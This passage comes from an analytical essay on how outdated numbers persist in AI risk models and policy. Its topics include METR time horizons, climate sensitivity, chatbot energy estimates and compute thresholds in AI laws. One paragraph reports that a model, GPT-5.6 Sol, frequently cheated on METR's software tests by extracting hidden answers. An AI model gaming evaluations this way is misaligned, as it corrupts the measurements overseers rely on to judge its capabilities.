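These figures measure different things: time per task, the value of a person's work, a researcher's output and a company's rate of progress. Replacing the early 19% slowdown with any of the later numbers would change what the input measures as well as its date.

### When the input is a growth rate

Some AI risk models take a rate of AI progress as an input, and any error in that rate compounds over time. The rate usually comes from METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the resulting chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

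Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR tested 13 models on 170 tasks for the original paper. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR has since estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and how long they take depends on which published doubling time an analyst uses. The dates below assume that the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested the model.

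| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 700 days | February 2028 |
| About four months | Later readings, from mid-2026 | 410 days | Late April 2027 |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 update, models since 2024 | 300 days | January 2027 |

The seven-month rate predicted too little growth in its first year. Starting from 59 minutes in early 2025, it predicts about 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval as 5 to 66 hours. The other two rates predict about 8 and 17 hours, both within that interval.

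Infobae's 2025 article on the original paper, citing *Nature*, already mentioned that the horizon had doubled faster during 2024, every three months. An analyst who copied only "seven months" left out the evidence that the rate was changing.

Replacing the seven-month doubling time with 89 days as a new constant would repeat the mistake. The January 2026 update gives 89 days for models since 2024 but 131 days for models since 2023, so the result depends on where the trend line starts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, summarises it as growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Doubling every 89 days would mean growth of 17 times a year. The post also forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once a training method that has driven recent gains takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

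Errors in the starting level matter less than errors in the doubling time. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% lower starting level delays the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours by 29 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by 67 days if it doubles every 207. Switching between those two doubling times moves the date by more than a year.

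METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are that long. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden answers. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, lists three estimates, none of which METR considers robust: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

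The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. For that model, the measurement uncertainty was larger than a year of drift, so the third premise fails. Updating the input in June 2026 would not necessarily have made it more accurate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Newsroom America also writes that the "original plot" showed a doubling every four months, but that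 is the later rate, not the one in the 2025 paper.

### Benchmark gains and practical gains

When a benchmark rises rapidly, a risk model's inputs may not be rising at the same speed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves other AI agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for basing its scale on the working times of a small, unrepresentative group of people.

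In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. A constant gap would lower the horizon at any given date without changing the doubling time. A widening gap means practical ability is also growing more slowly, so an analyst can't correct the benchmark by dividing it by a fixed number.

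METR's data also support this. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the time horizon rose about twelvefold. Over roughly the same year, the value multiplier that technical workers reported rose by about half, from 1.3 to 2. Both estimates are uncertain, but a modeller who assumed that uplift grew as fast as the time horizon would have greatly overestimated it.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. When a time horizon doubles, the hours of work double, but other things may not.

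Benchmark gains probably carry over to practice more for some kinds of harm than for others. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is often easy to check whether a software attack worked, so risk model inputs for cyberattacks may follow benchmarks more closely than inputs for laboratory work do.

### Calculating an input's useful life

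A modeller can estimate when drift will become larger than a study's sampling error. Let *m* be the measured value, *U* the upper end of its interval, and *T* the time the true value takes to double. Then:

**useful life = *T* × log₂(*U* ÷ *m*)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the measured value and the top of the interval. In the laboratory trial's pooled estimate for a typical task, *m* is 1.42 and *U* is 2.62, which are 0.88 doublings apart. If uplift doubles every 12 months, the estimate's useful life is about 10.6 months, from the end of the trial in August 2025 to July 2026. The paper appeared at least four months into that period.

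The 12 months is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast laboratory uplift grows. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed doubling time | Reason for trying it | Useful life | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Uplift grows as fast as the time horizon | 3.5 months | December 2025 |
| 12 months | Illustration | 10.6 months | July 2026 |
| 19 months | METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 17 months | January 2027 |
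| 37 months | Respondents' forecast of a rise from 2 to 2.5 by March 2027 | 33 months | May 2028 |

Oddly, the rule gives less precise studies a longer useful life. If uplift doubles every 12 months, the trial's main outcome, a ratio of 0.79 with the same upper limit, has a useful life of about 21 months. A trial four times as large would have an interval about half as wide on the logarithmic scale, and the 1.42 estimate would last only 5.3 months, even though the larger trial's result would be better. The useful life only marks when the printed interval stops covering the likely error, and a wide interval takes longer to reach that point.

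The formula also assumes that the study's central value was right at the time. If the true ratio was already 2 in August 2025, it would have passed 2.62 in under five months. Some ratios also can't double. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet group completed cell culture, so AI could have multiplied that rate by at most 1.8. For a falling input, the modeller can use the halving time and the distance to the lower end of the interval.

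For the fourth premise, that drift changes a decision, the modeller replaces the limit *U* with the value at which the decision would change. In the fraud example, the safeguard that halves average losses of $138 million a year is already worth buying at $30 million, and a rising success rate only strengthens the case for buying it. At $100 million, it isn't worth buying until average losses reach $200 million, which takes 6.4 months if the success rate doubles every 12 months.

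The ministry's range for the chance of success has a central value of 3% and runs up to 16%. Drift would take 29 months to reach the top of that range, and an analyst who waited until then would be almost two years late. An old input is most dangerous when the decision is close and the input is moving towards the point where the decision changes.

### Errors in both directions, and too many updates

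An old study can overstate a risk as well as understate it. A company may strengthen a model's safeguards after researchers test it, or defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do. An error in the original estimate can also offset later changes in the risk. The Los Alamos pilot's ratio of 3 on first attempts fell to about 1.5 when adjusted for its tiny sample. If uplift had then doubled, an analyst who had copied the original 3 would have had the right number by luck.

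Replacing an input after every new result is also a problem, because each result has its own random error. METR's report on Anthropic had a large effect in November 2026. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that the heavily redacted report "is missing too much", but several well-known forecasters became much more alarmed within weeks. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks most of these changes were in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that small changes in the rate of an exponential process can shift predicted dates considerably.

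The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose quickly that autumn. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an estimate of at least 1.5 from six weeks before METR's report, a later one of about 1.7, and METR's 1.9. All three figures are compatible with a single unchanged value, since METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but replacing the input each time would give the impression of rapid change. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's earlier forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year was a better candidate for replacement because it lies below that interval.

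Instead of choosing between the old result and the new one, a modeller can combine them and give the old one less weight because of its age. The calculation is the weighted average used earlier for priors, with one change: the modeller adds a variance for possible drift to the old study's own variance. Applied to METR's first trial and the returning developers in its second, it gives these results:

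| Treatment of the early-2025 trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, as if nothing had changed | +9% | −5% to +25% |
| Reduced weight, allowing for drift | −14% | −34% to +12% |
| No weight | −18% | −38% to +9% |

The middle row assumes that the true time ratio could have halved or doubled between the trials (a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale). The first trial then gets about 14% of the total weight. With full weight, it dominates the result because it measured the effect of early-2025 tools more precisely than the second trial measured the effect of later ones.

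All three rows use the second trial's result as reported and don't account for the ten people who took part in both trials. METR believes the second trial understates the speedup. An analyst who agrees should move the estimate further towards a time saving, and record how far and why.

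## How numbers persist in policy documents, and how to set a date for review

A modeller can revise her own spreadsheet in an afternoon, but the old value may remain for years in laws, forecasts and official reports that other people based on it. The best-studied example comes from climate science, where keeping a number unchanged had some benefit for policy.

### Four decades of 1.5 to 4.5 °C

In July 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Hansen (2024) recounts that the committee met for five days. According to Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), the estimate came largely from the world's first two global climate models. One gave 2 °C and the other 4 °C, and the committee's range extends from half a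 degree below the lower result to half a degree above the higher one.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues found in 1998 that international assessments had kept this range for two decades, even though climate science had changed dramatically. But the meaning of the numbers had changed. Lahn explains that modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. They doubled the carbon dioxide in each one and looked at how much it warmed, so the range described how far the models disagreed. Assessment writers then began to use the range as shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bert Bolin, who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), made it one of his main messages to the first conference of the UN climate convention. By then, policymakers treated climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet, which gave scientists a new reason to try to measure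 it.

The implied confidence changed as well. The 1979 range reflected a spread between two models, which is not a probability. By 2013 the IPCC was calling the same range "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%. A reader comparing the two documents could easily miss this change because the numbers are the same.

This helped policymaking because climate modellers, other scientists and government negotiators could all use the range without first agreeing on exactly what it meant. Scientists kept studying it as an open question, while negotiators treated it as firm enough to act on and didn't have to revisit the physics whenever a new model appeared.

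Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, write that the climate sensitivity range persisted for almost four decades, although the IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler objected that the constant range hid real progress. A range can stay the same while scientists learn more, because some discoveries may narrow it while others reveal new reasons for doubt.

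The lasting change came in 2020, when an international team finished four years of work combining evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates, and estimated a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. The IPCC adopted 2.5 to 4 °C the following year. Charney's range still contains all of the new one, largely because it was so wide. A planner who had used the whole of Charney's range since 1979 would have overstated the uncertainty but still included the values that scientists now favour, while one who had planned only for 1.5 °C would have been wrong.

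Lahn describes another climate number that had no such margin. Global warming potentials convert other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and the result depends on the period over which scientists add up the warming. In 1990 the IPCC offered three periods "as candidates for discussion". Methane's potential was 63 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 9 over 500. Governments settled on 100 years and used the resulting figures to set national commitments and trade carbon credits, treating 21 as a fixed property of methane.

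### Ten times a web search

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses about ten times as much electricity as a Google search is unusually easy to trace through official documents. The figures are roughly 3 watt-hours (Wh) for the query and 0.3 Wh for the search.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace the estimate that an exchange with a language model uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh) to two sources. In 2009, Google wrote on its blog that an average search used 0.3 Wh. In 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. That October, the researcher Alex de Vries multiplied the two figures in the journal *Joule* to get the estimate.

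Nobody had measured ChatGPT's electricity use. Hennessy worked for neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, and the search figure was already 14 years old. Hennessy was also talking about the cost of answering a query, and electricity is only part of that cost.

*How much energy does ChatGPT use* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, traces the figure to a different source, an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs that the consultancy SemiAnalysis published in February 2023. Both accounts are right, because De Vries's paper contains both calculations. The multiplication gives 3 Wh, and the SemiAnalysis estimate gives at most 2.9 Wh. Their agreement doesn't confirm the figure, because SemiAnalysis assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, far longer than a typical reply.

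The more precise-looking figure of 2.9 Wh then spread to energy organisations. Gizmodo Australia attributes the figures 0.3 and 2.9 Wh to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributes the same pair to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit. The matching digits suggest that both organisations took them from De Vries, but this is weaker evidence than a citation, so a careful analyst would record the link as probable.

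Later citations are explicit. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, and *Artificial intelligence*, a web page from the UN information centre UNRIC, both repeat the tenfold claim and credit the IEA. *ChatGPT, Deepseek & Co* (Trindade Pereira, 2025) takes the 2.9 Wh figure from EPRI and multiplies it by 9 billion searches a day to get nearly 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Slocum (2025), of the consumer group Public Citizen, repeated the ratio in written testimony to a US House committee. Testimony is one person's statement, but a later author could cite it as a congressional document and make it sound like a finding of Congress.

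Journalists rarely reported the doubts. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold ratio. Three quarters gave an energy estimate without mentioning its uncertainty or source, and only 5% explicitly called for caution or more transparency.

### The lower estimates

Epoch AI's recalculation is short enough to follow by hand:

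1. A typical answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, has about 500 tokens. Each takes about 200 billion calculations, which makes 10^14 in total.
2. An Nvidia H100 chip running at full speed would need 0.1 seconds for this. Chips serving chatbots manage only about a tenth of full speed, so the answer takes one second of a chip's time.
3. The chip and its share of the data centre draw about 1,050 watts. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh.

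With SemiAnalysis's assumption of 2,000 tokens per answer, this calculation gives about 1.2 Wh, so answer length alone explains a factor of four. The rest of the difference comes mainly from a newer chip, a model with fewer active parameters and a more realistic figure for power use.

Company figures followed within months. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* reports a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini*, Ritchie (2025) adds one from Google and revises her earlier article, which had used 3 Wh. The United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly higher value and describes it as conservative.

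| Date | Wh per query | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2.9 to 3 | De Vries | ChatGPT in early 2023 |
| February 2025 | 0.3 | Epoch AI | A typical GPT-4o text query; other assumptions give 0.1 to 4 |
| June 2025 | 0.34 | Altman | An average ChatGPT query, with no published method |
| August 2025 | 0.24 | Google | The median text prompt to its Gemini model |
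| June 2026 | 0.42 | Aczel and colleagues | A ChatGPT text prompt |

Some official and policy documents reflect the newer evidence. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, uses 0.34 and 0.2 Wh. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* keeps the 2.9 Wh figure but dates it to 2024 and puts newer medians of 0.24 to 0.3 Wh beside it. The date should strictly be 2023, but a reader can see that the figure is old and that newer estimates are lower. Similarly, the US telecommunications agency kept most of the caveats when it cited the 2024 planning experiments.

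The tenfold ratio has lasted longer than the 3 Wh figure. The Peninsula reports that, according to the United Nations University study, an internet search with AI may use ten times as much energy as a conventional one. If an AI search uses the study's 0.42 Wh, the ratio implies that a conventional search now uses about 0.04 Wh, far less than in 2009. Search engines may have become that much more efficient, but comparing a 2026 chatbot with a 2009 search can't confirm the ratio. In that comparison, a ChatGPT query would use about as much energy as a conventional search. The same study gives 2.9 Wh as the energy for generating an image. That figure has the same digits but is a different quantity, so anyone tracing the number has to check what it measures.

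De Vries's figure is also still useful as a warning. Global Footprint Network (2026), an organisation that measures human demand on nature, notes that his study, by then three years old, implies consumption roughly ten times the organisation's own estimate. It treats this as a sign that its estimate may be low, and asks readers for better data. Because it gives the study's age, readers can decide how much weight to give a figure from early 2023.

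The lower figures will go out of date too. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, 2.9 Wh in early 2023 would have fallen to 0.03 Wh by early 2025, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's pessimistic assumptions may explain part of the gap. The IEA's rate also applies to a fixed task, whereas a typical query changes as people switch to more capable models. The IEA also says that video, reasoning and agentic tasks (in which AI works through many steps by itself) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. An analyst who kept using 0.3 Wh as "the energy of an AI query" could soon overestimate the energy for simple questions and greatly underestimate it for these other tasks.

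Something similar has already happened to an older claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. Luccioni and colleagues, one of whom led the 2019 study behind the claim, explain that its estimate of 284 tonnes covered an unusually large automated search for a better model design. Other training runs in the study emitted as little as 12 kilograms, so the figure was far too high for ordinary training. Meta has since reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times the 2019 estimate, so the figure is now far too low for the largest models.

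### Compute thresholds: numbers chosen and then copied

Laws on advanced AI contain a different kind of persistent number, a threshold for the total operations used to train a model. Regulators use it to identify the most powerful models because they can't easily measure a model's dangers, and developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they start training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26.

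No experiment found that danger begins at either threshold. Negotiators added the EU figure of 10^25 operations in late 2023, when outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two rivals. The American figure of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's estimated total and probably above every model then in existence. The EU and the US were looking at the same industry in the same few months and chose figures a factor of ten apart, which is good evidence that policy judgement determined them.

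| Text | Threshold | Status | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Duties on developers have applied since August 2025 | The Commission can amend it unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The Commerce Department was to update its technical conditions regularly |
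| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | A state agency could have revised the computing threshold from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | The legislature must pass an amendment; a state department makes yearly recommendations |

The American threshold of 10^26 is still in use after the executive order that introduced it was revoked. The Commerce Department used it in a proposed reporting rule in September 2024 and again in a January 2025 export-control rule, which it abandoned four months later. California enacted the same threshold eight months after the order was revoked, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses it too. Copying the number was sensible in one respect, since a company would rather face one threshold than four. But a reader who finds 10^26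 in several laws may assume that several expert bodies examined the question and reached the same answer.

Lahn writes that the scientific literature usually treats the 2 °C limit on global warming as a political target, while public debate often presents it as a scientific one. Similarly, a modeller who uses 10^26 operations as the point at which an AI model's risk begins to rise is treating an administrative cut-off as a risk threshold, which nobody has measured.

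The models that a fixed threshold covers also change over time. As training budgets grew, more models exceeded the thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above 10^25 operations, so the European threshold no longer picked out only a few leaders. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The EU Act allows for both effects by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model carries no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it.

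### The case for leaving a number alone

The clearest advantage of stable numbers is predictability. A company planning a training run of several months needs to know which rules will apply when it ends, and a threshold that changed with every new published estimate would be nearly useless.

Fixed inputs make results comparable over time. The IPCC has raised methane's 100-year warming potential from 21 to 28. A country that emits 10 million tonnes of methane a year would see its total rise from 210 to 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, even though its emissions had not changed. If it changed the factor halfway through a record, the jump would look like a failure of policy. Climate reporting avoids this by recalculating earlier years whenever the factor changes. An AI modeller can likewise publish last year's estimate with both the old and the new input, so that readers can separate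 a change in the world from a change in the method.

Fixing a number also makes it harder for people who want a particular answer to change it. The US government's "social cost of carbon" is its estimate of the damage caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7, the Biden administration restored it to $51, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted $190. New research explains some of the final rise, but the first cut came mostly from policy choices to count only damage inside the United States and to give less weight to the future. A ministry that can change its uplift estimate at any time may likewise find reasons to do so just before an awkward decision.

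The harm from keeping an outdated number depends on how it is used. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. That comes to 0.38 TWh a year at 0.42 Wh per prompt, or 2.6 TWh at the older figure of 2.9 Wh. The IEA puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, so ChatGPT's share is either 0.1% or 0.5%. A grid planner could have kept the older figure for years with almost no harm. Someone advising people on whether to use a chatbot or a search engine would have given badly outdated advice, because that advice rested entirely on the tenfold ratio between the two.

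These arguments support changing numbers on a known schedule and by a known rule, but they are much weaker as a defence of having no schedule. Keeping a value fixed for a year and then reviewing it gives companies and modellers most of the predictability they need. A mandatory review date also gives officials less freedom to choose a convenient moment.

### An entry for a policy document

A number with a review date needs a record of what the reviewer should check. The entry below builds on the six details recommended earlier for tracing a study, adding what an institution needs to act on them.

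This example uses the laboratory trial of mid-2025 as the source of an input to the baseline version of Righetti's model of deliberately started epidemics. The input is the factor by which AI multiplies the chance that people without a doctorate in biology succeed at laboratory work. Suppose a government report recommends an additional safeguard if the model's yearly probability of an epidemic is above 0.25%.

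| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Risk ratio of 1.6 (median; the mean is 1.9), entered in December 2026 for current AI systems |
| Range | 0.48 to 5.2 (95% interval, lognormal) |
| Source study | Hong and colleagues (2026): 4 of 77 novices succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it, a ratio of 0.79. Combined at one quarter of its weight with a prior ratio of 2; the prior and the weight are the modeller's judgement |
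| System tested | The leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers |
| Date of data | June to August 2025 |
| Effect on the conclusion | Yearly probability of 0.19%, or 0.14% to 0.34% across the range. The recommendation changes at a ratio of about 3.1 |
| Person responsible | The head of risk modelling, by name and post, with a named deputy |
| Review date | 1 July 2027 |
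| Review trigger | A randomised trial with an AI system released in 2026 or later reports novices' success at comparable laboratory tasks; or new evidence changes another input enough to bring the yearly probability within 0.03 percentage points of 0.25% |

The "effect on the conclusion" field takes the most work to fill in and is the most useful. In Righetti's baseline, people with biology doctorates account for a probability of about 0.12% a year and everyone else for about 0.042%. Only the second part changes with this input, so the total is 0.12% plus 0.042% times the ratio, which reaches 0.25% at a ratio of 3.1. With a median of 1.6 and the range above, there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is higher than that. One line can therefore tell a reader that the recommendation probably stands and that a ratio above 3.1 would overturn it. But the line covers only this input, and Righetti's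 range for the baseline is much wider.

The review date follows from the same figure. If the ratio doubles every 12 months, then under the useful-life rule it would reach the decision limit of 3.1 in just under a year, around November 2027. Starting the review in July leaves time to question a new panel of experts before then. If the modeller has no idea how fast the ratio is changing, she should choose an earlier date.

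A good trigger for review is an event that an outsider could observe and prove. "Significant advances in AI" is a poor trigger because people will disagree about whether they have happened, and a trigger based on new model releases would prompt a review every few weeks. The first trigger in the table depends on new measurements of the quantity itself. It applies whether a trial finds a large effect or none, which makes it harder to review the number only when new results point in one direction.

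The entry should also state what happens if nobody carries out the review. One workable rule is that the value expires after 1 July 2027. The report may still print it after that date, but only with the word "expired" beside it and a wider range. Old values should stay in the record with their dates and the reasons for each change, so a reader who sees 1.6 in another document can check when it applied.

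### Review clauses in existing law

Existing laws contain most of these fields, though seldom all of them for the same number. For the 10^25 threshold, the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024 makes the Commission responsible and lists what might justify a change, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It sets no date for reviewing the threshold itself, which the Commission is to amend "when necessary". By contrast, the Commission must check the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

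California's SB 53 sets a date for review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions that include the 10^26 threshold. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance if the law would apply to them. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere, which helps companies but could keep 10^26 in place simply because other legislatures copied it. The department can only recommend changes, so the number stays until the legislature acts.

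A date and a responsible official may still not be enough to get a number reviewed. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards, and the science behind them, every five years. In 1978 the agency set its limit for lead at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and it didn't change the limit until 2008, when it cut it to 0.15. By then an environmental group had sued the agency over the missed reviews, and a judge had ordered it to complete one.
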